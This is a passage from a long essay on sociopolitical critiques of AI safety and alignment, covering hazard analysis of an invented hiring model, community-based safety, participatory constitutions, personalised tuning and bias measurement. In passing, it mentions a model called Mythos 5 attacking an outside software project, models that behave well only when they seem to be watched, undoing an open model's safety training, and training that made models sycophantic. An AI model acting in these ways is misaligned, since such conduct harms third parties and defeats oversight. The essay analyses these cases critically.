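| Feedback | Performance reviews of people the firm hired | Reviews, appeals, and interviews with some low-ranked applicants |
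| Understanding | Managers take a low rank to mean low ability | Managers know what the rank measures and whom it tends to miss |

The feedback problem is easy to overlook. If 18 of the 20 people hired do well, managers see a 90 per cent success rate but learn nothing about the 900 applicants whose files nobody opened. The firm could interview 50 of those applicants, chosen at random, without telling the interviewers how the model ranked them. If five are as good as the people it hired, the best estimate is that the model missed about 90 capable applicants, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 200. That would be enough to show a problem, but the firm would need more interviews to learn whether carers are affected most.

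An applicant who appeals needs the reason for her rejection, a reviewer who can put her back on the list, and a decision before the firm fills the post. Leveson counts a correct action at the wrong time as a control error, so a successful appeal that takes thirty days is little use if the firm hires within fourteen. Managers should also hear about successful appeals, because otherwise the firm will correct its mistakes only for people with the time and confidence to complain.

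These controls may weaken over time. Dobbe repeats Leveson's warning that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. Suppose recruiters overrule the model in 12 per cent of cases in January and 1 per cent in December. The fall could mean that the model has improved or that the recruiters have stopped checking its output. Dobbe also cites the concern that "human oversight" can become a formality, leaving junior staff to take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

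An evaluator could test the model alone by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, dialect or years out of work. This takes little effort and can reveal a fault before anyone loses a job. Recruiters reading one application at a time would probably never notice the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured. But the evaluator would not learn whether recruiters have time to overrule the model or whether applicants can appeal. Kroll and colleagues therefore call such tests necessary but insufficient, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the same point about even well-executed model evaluations.

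The firm needs both kinds of analysis. The main drawback of Leveson's method is its cost. One good test of a model can serve every employer that buys the model, but each employer would need its own hazard analysis, and many would be tempted to copy one from a template.

### Who decides what counts as a loss

The analysis also depends on its first step, listing the losses. If the firm's managers had done this by themselves, they might have named only one loss, hiring people who do badly, and concluded that the system was already fairly safe.

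*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* discusses such decisions using the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. For example, a developer may have to choose between an accurate model that nobody can explain to applicants and a less accurate one that recruiters can explain. More measurements will not settle the choice. The paper proposes letting affected people object at every stage, from deciding what a system is for to running it. They should have "exit", a way to leave without penalty, and "voice", a way to press for changes. Rejected applicants have little of either, especially if other employers use the same model.

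The 2019 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* discusses a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, a disproportionate 40 per cent were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for high-risk tasks. The paper treats the dispute as a conflict between two meanings of protection, one based on private contracts and the other on public assurances.

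Leveson's approach suggests checking whether anything makes the police use the recommended threshold. If an officer can lower it without anyone noticing, Amazon's recommendation hasn't controlled the hazard.

Managers and applicants might still deliberate for months without agreeing, and the system's owner would then normally get its way. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists, but it does not specify how much dissent should rule out building it.

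### Safety as a lived practice

Writers on AI safety often compare it to car safety. Kroll and colleagues recall that Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. Advocates of community-based safety think that better cars and better rules are only part of what makes people safe. They also ask what people do when they must travel despite dangers that neither carmakers nor governments have removed, and they give three historical examples.

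How safe a road is depends on the place and on whether someone uses the road or lives in its way. The Pan-American Highway runs from Alaska to Argentina, apart from a roadless stretch of forest between Panama and Colombia. It includes both motorways and mountain roads, so drivers need local knowledge of where it floods or where they should not stop at night. A road through the forest might make travel safer for truck drivers while exposing the people who live there to loggers and settlers.

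The second history is that of the *Green Book*, which Victor Hugo Green, a Black postal worker in New York, began publishing in 1936. It told Black motorists which hotels, restaurants and garages would serve them under segregation. In "sundown towns", Black people who stayed after dark risked arrest or attack, however safe their cars were. Officials often enforced segregation, so motorists had to rely on what other travellers and business owners knew. This history adds the idea that the danger may come from the authorities, in which case the people exposed to it are likely to understand it best.

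The third example concerns the Virgen del Carmen, the patron saint of transport workers in Colombia and some other Latin American countries. Around her feast day in July, drivers decorate their trucks and buses and have priests bless them. The ritual lets people in a dangerous job acknowledge the danger together, though it does not fix mechanical faults. It also concerns the feeling of safety, and people can feel more or less safe than the accident rate warrants. This is a reason for caution, since a driver who feels protected may take more risks.

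People affected by AI could develop similar practices. For instance, rejected job applicants could keep a shared list of employers whose software marks down carers. Carers would waste less time on hopeless applications, and the list might reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see.

But the invented firm would go on rejecting carers. The *Green Book* has the same weakness as a model for safety, because it helped people avoid segregation without ending it. Green looked forward to a time when nobody would need his guide. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which followed years of protest and litigation, outlawed segregation in hotels and restaurants. Defenders can fairly answer that a family driving south in 1940 could not wait until 1964. Advocates of community-based safety also propose it as a supplement to other measures where those fall short. The risk is that a company or government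 will treat people's skill at avoiding harm as a reason to do nothing about it.

### Gendered abuse and the option not to build

Women who face sexual abuse online are often told to protect themselves. Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Geographies of Hope*, criticise this reliance on individual responsibility. Their main concern is fake sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent. They cite a count of 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023. Of these, 98 per cent were pornographic, and 99 per cent of the victims were women. People have used such material to discredit women politicians and journalists in Ghana, Namibia and Senegal.

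A case described by Huang and colleagues shows why local knowledge matters. An 18-year-old woman was killed after a manipulated photograph of her beside her boyfriend spread on Facebook. A filter that checked only for nudity would have let the picture through. Huang and colleagues also object that the European Union's "notice-and-action" rules, under which platforms respond to reports of illegal content, apply only after the content has been posted, which may be too late when a picture can put a woman's life at risk.

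Their alternative draws on feminist and decolonial thought and has five parts, with initials that spell ABCDE:

- *Alliances* would give affected communities a share in making the rules.
- *Beta-testing* means trying out policies with the people who will live under them.
- *Collective rights* would protect groups as well as individuals, including their data.
- *Design justice* calls for systems that marginalised people help to create and can understand.
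- *Empowerment* includes binding duties on platforms and states to protect users.

They also want women to be free to enjoy intimacy online, so rules that simply drive women offline would count as a failure.

The binding duties are the most definite of these proposals. Huang and colleagues base the framework on policy documents, campaigners' writings and news coverage, but this evidence cannot show whether the framework would reduce abuse. They also trace some of the danger to patriarchy and honour-based cultures. A woman may therefore be most at risk from her own community, and giving its leaders more say over safety could increase that risk. Alliances led by feminist groups might avoid this problem, but someone would still have to decide who represents the community.

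Beta-testing also requires consent. The 2019 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* quotes a complaint by Phoenix residents about Waymo's self-driving cars: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

Prison abolitionists ask whether an institution should exist before asking how to improve it. Some critics of AI take the same approach. Luke Stark, for example, has compared face recognition to plutonium and thinks regulation should make its use extremely rare. Chordia and colleagues (2025) describe transformative justice as an attempt to replace oppressive systems with community-based alternatives, and discuss a neighbourhood social work programme as a way to make people safer. A city that took this view would consider hiring social workers before considering how to audit a crime-prediction tool.

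Abolitionists do not always reject AI, however. In *AI for Abolition?*, Carolyn Wang and colleagues interviewed nine people who help to repair harm without relying on punishment. Six of them later joined a session to imagine technology that might support their work. The researchers are using the results to design a test for language models. Annotators will choose between pairs of answers and rate each one on, for instance, whether it avoids punitive language and recognises when courts or other official channels would cause more harm. The team plans to adopt the simplest model that meets the practitioners' needs. The work is at an early stage, and the team has not yet shown that any model meets those needs.

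Whether refusal helps depends on what people would do without the system. If a city declines to buy face recognition, its residents remain as free from that surveillance as they were before. If the invented firm scraps its hiring model, the decisions go back to recruiters who used to reject the same kinds of people as the model did. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether refusal alone can lead to a more just society, and the hiring case suggests that often it cannot.

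### Unjust institutions and uncontrollable models

Leveson's theory explains how to keep a system within limits, but people can use it to enforce bad limits. A sundown town could meet all four of Dobbe's conditions. It had a goal, police who could enforce it, residents who reported strangers, and an accurate idea of how fear would keep Black travellers away. Dobbe concedes that system safety methods "solidify and impose power relationships". He wants vulnerable people to be included in the discussion, but they could still lose the argument.

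Leveson's principle that blame is the enemy of safety raises another difficulty. Workers who fear punishment tend to hide mistakes, so investigators learn more by asking how the whole system contributed. This resembles Young's view that people share a responsibility to reform unjust structures even when none of them is guilty. But some harm does have culprits, and a rule against blame would protect a manager who knew that the ranking model discriminated and kept using it. Dobbe's remedy is a "just culture", in which an organisation agrees beforehand how it will judge such conduct and who may appeal.

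Neither institutions nor communities have a ready answer to a model that resists control. Kroll and colleagues reject the very question of risk "from AI", especially when it distracts from how real systems fail. Their warning about priorities is sensible, but it is a weak reason to dismiss the danger. Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project, described in the previous section, shows that a model's own actions can cause trouble.

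*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes the danger more seriously and applies Leveson's hazard analysis to a very simple control system. As a hopeful comparison, it notes that a chief executive can direct thousands of people who together know far more than the executive. But it acknowledges that controlling a superintelligent AI would be a different challenge, and that nobody could build an effective control structure for an uncontrollable one.

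Dobbe's conditions at least help to locate the problem. A model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest that people are watching gives them false feedback, and people who cannot follow its reasoning will struggle to predict what it will do. Fixing either problem takes the kind of technical research that critics consider too narrow. A community's experience may help it cope with a dangerous system, but does not give it a way to shut the system down.

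Some safety researchers want their own field to pay more attention to politics. Casper's *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* makes this point in its title. Richard Ngo's *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) argues that the field has become influential enough to do serious damage. Unlike a failed start-up, which mostly hurts itself, a bad law can hurt everyone. Ngo compares this kind of damage to that of environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which he provocatively says caused climate change.

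Ngo describes two fears that divide the field. People who fear anarchy worry that AI will let small groups build biological weapons, so they favour central control, while people who fear concentrated power worry about who would hold that control, so they favour spreading AI widely. He thinks both have a point. He wants rules with strong checks and balances, comparable to those in the American constitution, and would not be satisfied with an agency that can simply permit or forbid AI systems.

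This addresses a weakness in Leveson's hierarchy, its need for somebody at the top. It gives less support to the critics' account of injustice, because Ngo worries mainly about bureaucracy and political polarisation and does not discuss discrimination by AI. He calls his answers tentative. One is that people with this much influence need good character. A reader called Raemon replied that being virtuous does not tell anyone what to do. Checks and balances are easier to put into practice. At the invented firm, they would prevent the manager who decides whether to keep using the model from also deciding applicants' appeals against it.

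## Changing whose values AI follows

An appeals manager at the invented firm could put a rejected carer back on the shortlist, but the model would still rank the next carer low. Some critics therefore want to change what the model learns. They would keep alignment as a technique but have different people supply the values.

### Duties that depend on the situation

Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM, uses the term "moral absolutism" for companies building one set of ethical rules into models that others cannot modify, a practice he compares to colonial rule. He adds that alignment methods need explicit instructions, whereas many societies have taught morality through stories, masks, sculpture and dance.

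Hiring raters from more countries may not help much. Varshney writes that the firms that supply raters make them apply the AI company's values instead of their own, sometimes by withholding pay.

His alternative comes from Hindu moral thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*), such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, from duties particular to a context (*viśeṣa-dharma*). A soldier may believe in non-violence and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor may believe in honesty and still lie to protect a patient from shock. People work out these duties partly by comparing their situation with those in the epics. A father and son facing a dilemma would look there for a father and son who faced a similar one.

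To give AI this flexibility, Varshney wants open models, which anyone can download and adjust. He recommends a cheap method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves them alone and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

adjusted weights = original weights + B × A

Suppose the original matrix has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. A community could train this correction without retraining the whole model. Varshney imagines a public library of corrections and a controller that picks one or more to suit each conversation.

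Some of this already works. Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service in East Africa, further trained the open model Llama 2 on Swahili text and on questions about health, farming and other local subjects. But when Varshney wrote in 2024, nobody had tried such a controller on language models, and there were no standard tests for harms specific to one context.

Varshney also worries that open models would be of little use to a community that could not afford the computers to adjust them, and illustrates this with a story from the *Mahābhārata*. A royal archery teacher refuses to teach Ekalavya, a tribal youth, who then masters the bow alone in front of a statue of the teacher. The teacher demands Ekalavya's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use his skill.

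### Outsiders at risk, and members at risk

The method that adds a local norm can also remove a safeguard. Varshney cites a public version of Llama 2 whose makers undid its alignment. He answers the worry that such models are dangerous by citing an argument by Bommasani and colleagues that open models add negligible risk. He also calls the case for tighter control paternalistic.

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, as when a company stops a community from changing a model's advice about marriage. A ban on help with nerve agents or malware is not paternalistic, because it protects outsiders who never accepted the risk. The estimate by Bommasani and colleagues also dates from 2023, so it is of little use for judging a model like Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project in 2026.

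As a compromise, a developer could keep the model on its own computers, let communities train corrections there, and test each correction for dangerous effects. Varshney would probably object, since he considers OpenAI's customisable "GPTs" superficial because they leave the company's moral framework in place. Communities would still have more control than they do now, as long as the developer rejected only corrections that endangered other people.

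Members of the community may also need protection. Varshney's account of particular duties includes those that come from a person's station and family, and a caste system also assigns duties by station. He acknowledges critics who say that nostalgic accounts of a tolerant Hinduism do a disservice to social justice. They point to patriarchal texts and to the oppression of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. In reply, he quotes a writer named Siddhartha, who holds that people can now separate Hinduism from caste and gender hierarchy.

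That may be true of the tradition, but a developer would still have to deal with whatever values a particular community supplied. Suppose village elders adjust an advice model to tell young women they must marry the man their father chooses. The common duty not to harm others seems to count against this. But the doctor's lie shows that a particular duty can override a common one, so someone other than the elders has to decide which exceptions are legitimate.

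Universal principles could give the young women an argument against the elders. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a source for Anthropic's constitution, says that marriage requires the free consent of both spouses, although Varshney regards the declaration as open to the charge of colonialism. A workable version of his proposal would need a few protections that no community could remove, and a way for dissenting members to object to the community's other choices.

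### A voting guide and a game character

Peter and Devlin like Varshney's use of LoRA but object that he offers a single design for every situation. They set three requirements for alignment. *Context* means stating whom a system is aligned with and for what purpose, *pluralism* means leaving room for conflicting views, and *participation* means giving the people affected real influence. Two fictional products show how applying these requirements can lead to different results.

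One proposal is a chatbot that advises voters. It would draw its answers from sources approved by democratic institutions, political parties or trusted third parties. Peter and Devlin suggest RLHF for this product, despite its cost, because mode collapse, which makes stories dull, could help give all voters consistent information. The chatbot would practise "Overton pluralism", which means presenting the range of reasonable positions on a question. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design it, and a central authority could settle disputes they could not resolve.

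This design also addresses the fear that plural models will reinforce people's prejudices. A chatbot that adapted to each user's politics, or a separate chatbot for each party, might create echo chambers. A single chatbot that shows everyone the main arguments on each side is less likely to do so. But deciding which positions are reasonable is difficult. Established parties, for example, would have an interest in leaving out a new rival.

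The other product is a language model that supplies the dialogue for every minor character in a video game. Here mode collapse would be a fault, because very different characters might all tell the same jokes. Peter and Devlin prefer "steerable pluralism", in which the model takes on one perspective at a time. Each community would train its own LoRA correction and license it to game studios, and could withdraw the licence if a storyline demeaned the community. They compare this with how a Māori community licenses data about itself and decides who may use it.

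A studio might try to save money by adding a correction for elderly people to one for working-class people. Peter and Devlin warn that elderly working-class people may have traits that neither correction contains, such as a wariness of authority, and that adding the two would exclude them from their own portrayal. A group that disliked its community's version could make another only if it had the money and skills.

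Peter and Devlin accept that their proposal could slide into a naive relativism in which people justify oppression as culture. They think studios may have to block communities that advocate violence, which would give some of the power back to the studios. Licensing could also let communities block critical portraits as well as demeaning ones. For example, a writer who grew up in a strict religious community might want to portray its leaders harshly, and those leaders could refuse the licence.

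The invented firm's hiring model differs from both products because it has to produce one shortlist, and showing recruiters a range of views would not tell them whom to interview. Under the context requirement, the firm would at least have to admit that its model serves the employer.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt to let the public write a model's principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ideas that training could not implement, which left 275 statements.

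Voting patterns divided the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher. They chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would score 0.57 and fail, however small the second group was.

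*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula only partly addresses this, because it protects groups that vote differently on many questions but gives no special protection to a minority spread across both groups. If disabled participants made up a tenth of each group and all rejected a rule about disability, while everyone else approved it, the rule would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass. The researchers balanced their sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not let them include it.

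Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, to check whether the model relies on stereotypes. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The model's political lean also barely changed, though it more often declined to give political opinions.

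This result counts against a simple version of the reproduction argument. Ordinary Americans presumably share many of their society's prejudices, but the model trained on the principles they endorsed was less prejudiced than the one trained on the company's. This fits Walzer's view that a society's professed ideals can be better than its conduct. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. A model that avoids stereotypes in a quiz could also still mark people down for years out of work. The participants' rules could conflict, and the researchers left the model to resolve the conflicts.

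### Smaller groups and narrower questions

A project called STELA prioritised discussion over a large number of participants. According to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), the researchers held focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. Only 44 people took part, but Peter and Devlin praise the conditions, which seem to have included good pay and time for debate. *CALMA* (2025) adds that the researchers set the themes in advance and selected the sample dialogues that participants judged.

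The researchers then merged the participants' views into one set of rules. One was that an AI "should not pretend to know the user personally". This rule is sensible for a bank's chatbot but would ruin a game character who is supposed to be the player's sister, which illustrates Peter and Devlin's complaint about rules without a context.

Newer projects ask about particular uses of AI. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* reports on Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots for which community members and specialists chose together what to test and how to judge the answers. Peter and Devlin also mention a dataset that Rose and colleagues were assembling in 2025, with the views of about 15,000 people in five countries on ten specific uses of AI. A larger sample makes disagreements between groups easier to see, but someone still has to decide what to do about them.

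### What companies did with the answers

Peter and Devlin say that Anthropic adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, largely confirms this. The company added one principle from the public process, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and kept most of the principles it had published in May 2023.

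About half the ideas already appeared in both constitutions, so a single addition does not mean that Anthropic ignored everything else the public wanted. Peter and Devlin's description of this overlap as low is debatable. The document covers only the Claude 3 models, so it cannot show what went into later ones.

Anthropic has not since handed the drafting to the public. *Claude’s Constitution* says that the current text describes the company's own intentions and is the final authority on its vision for the model. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped write it.

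For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

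The 80 per cent is weaker support for the document than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The company also chose the prompts and required participants to read English. Researchers and AI models turned the rankings into proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and says such an automated process may not confer enough legitimacy.

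Critics call it "participation-washing" when an organisation collects people's views or labour in the name of inclusion but gives them no influence over the product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found 26 organisations whose guidance encourages companies to share power over AI's design, and describes a disconnect between that guidance and what companies do. Peter and Devlin place all the earlier projects they review, including STELA and Anthropic's, at the consultative end of the scale, because participants could advise but not decide.

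Companies have a reasonable defence for keeping a veto. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule might allow mass manipulation. Participants who rank single answers have no reason to think about that risk. A veto can also protect a minority from a popular but harmful rule. These are good reasons to review the public's proposals, but they don't explain why the company alone should review them. An outside body could hear appeals against rejected proposals, and participants could check the final wording.

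Even binding participation might leave a product's purpose unchanged. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) gives the example of software that landlords buy to screen tenants using eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. Klein and D'Ignazio would instead design AI for tenants, who lack tools for finding out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Such a tool might have warned Sandy, the sales clerk in Young's story, about a bad landlord, but it would not have paid her deposit.

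### Tuning a model to each person

Developers could also learn each person's preferences instead of looking for one set of rules. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) made this possible on a fairly large scale by linking 8,011 conversations with language models to detailed profiles of 1,500 people, who scored the models' answers and described how they wanted AI to behave. The participants lived in 75 countries, but the sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

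Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to test whether personal tuning works. Each participant talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the standard model. Another received a written description of the participant, and a third had been trained on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings. The fourth had also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings, and it read this code before every message.

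Participants preferred the two versions trained on PRISM ratings, but the personal code added surprisingly little to the pooled training. This is some evidence against the view that fair treatment requires a separate model for each outlook. However, the experiment measured overall satisfaction with a conversation, and an average can hide a rare but serious need, as in the Pell Grant example.

Training on the ratings also made the models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded both traits in the short term. Personalisation was not the only cause of these changes, because the pooled version changed in the same way. The finding somewhat supports the fear that models will confirm their users' prejudices, though Kirk and colleagues did not test whether anyone became more prejudiced. Their results suggest that a developer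 who wants a model to challenge users should not train it only on what they enjoy.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated people ranked the four versions roughly as the real ones had, but they predicted individual judgements poorly, raised different topics and were much more alike. A company that replaced a public consultation with simulated citizens would therefore lose much of the variety the consultation was meant to find.

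### Measuring the pull towards the norm

Rios-Sialer wants to measure what a model leaves out. The proposal draws on the queer theorist Sara Ahmed, who describes norms as a force that turns people in the same direction and makes some lives easier to imagine than others. In a language model, the norm is the average of the answers it tends to give, and queerness, in this broad sense, is any departure from it.

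The people affected first choose which features matter and score every answer on each feature from 0 to 1. An answer's distance from the norm, or deviance, is then:

deviance = √(average over the features of (answer's score − model's average score)²)

Rios-Sialer tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, by asking for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In some versions of the test, the researcher supplied the opening words and the model continued from there. Three other AI models judged 201 stories for each version, with these average results:

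| Opening words | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 1.7% | 72.6% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| The same, then "his partner" | 86.7% | 11.6% | 68.3% | 19.9% |
| The same, then "her partner" | 0.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, then "their partner" | 3.5% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.7% |

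By default, the model almost always wrote about a different-sex couple and hardly ever about a male nurse. Sometimes it made the nurse a woman despite the word "his". In one story, "the nurse and his partner" became Sarah, who works double shifts in uniform, and Marcus, who reheats her dinner.

The deviance score measures how far a story is from this norm. With no opening words supplied, a story about a female nurse who marries a man scores 0.14, and one about a male nurse who marries a man scores 0.93.

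Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. The word "partner" alone cannot explain the result, since "her partner" produced almost no same-sex couples. But the test did not include men in other jobs. If "the engineer and his partner" also produced same-sex couples a fifth of the time, the association would be with men who have partners, not with nursing. The test also used only one request on one older model and did not compare that model with its version before alignment, so it cannot show that safety training caused the pattern.

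The stories written without an opening did not reveal the effect of the word "his", so an auditor who looked only at a model's overall behaviour could miss a bias that appears when a user mentions a particular kind of person.

To counter the norm, Rios-Sialer proposes "xeno-reproduction", a term from feminist theory for reproducing the strange instead of the same. One version changes the chance of each answer according to its deviance:

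new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × deviance)

This has the same form as the result of RLHF, with deviance in place of approval. At a strength of 5, the story about two men would become about 53 times as likely relative to the story about a woman and a man. If it started as one story in 1,000 and the rest were all about a woman and a man, its share would rise to about 5 per cent. A story the model never writes would stay at zero. Rios-Sialer has not yet tested whether any of this works in practice.

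An unusual answer can be a bad one, such as a story in which the nurse poisons her patients. Rios-Sialer therefore adds terms that reward wanted features and penalise unwanted ones such as toxicity, and accepts that some narrowing of a model's answers is healthy. But people must then agree on which features to reward or penalise. Managers at the invented firm might ask for a wider mix of universities on the shortlist and never think of carers.

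Rios-Sialer thinks the affected communities should choose the features, and warns that the same tools could help someone suppress diversity. Some minorities prefer to stay hidden for their own protection, so a developer who wanted to generate more stories about them would need to ask them first.
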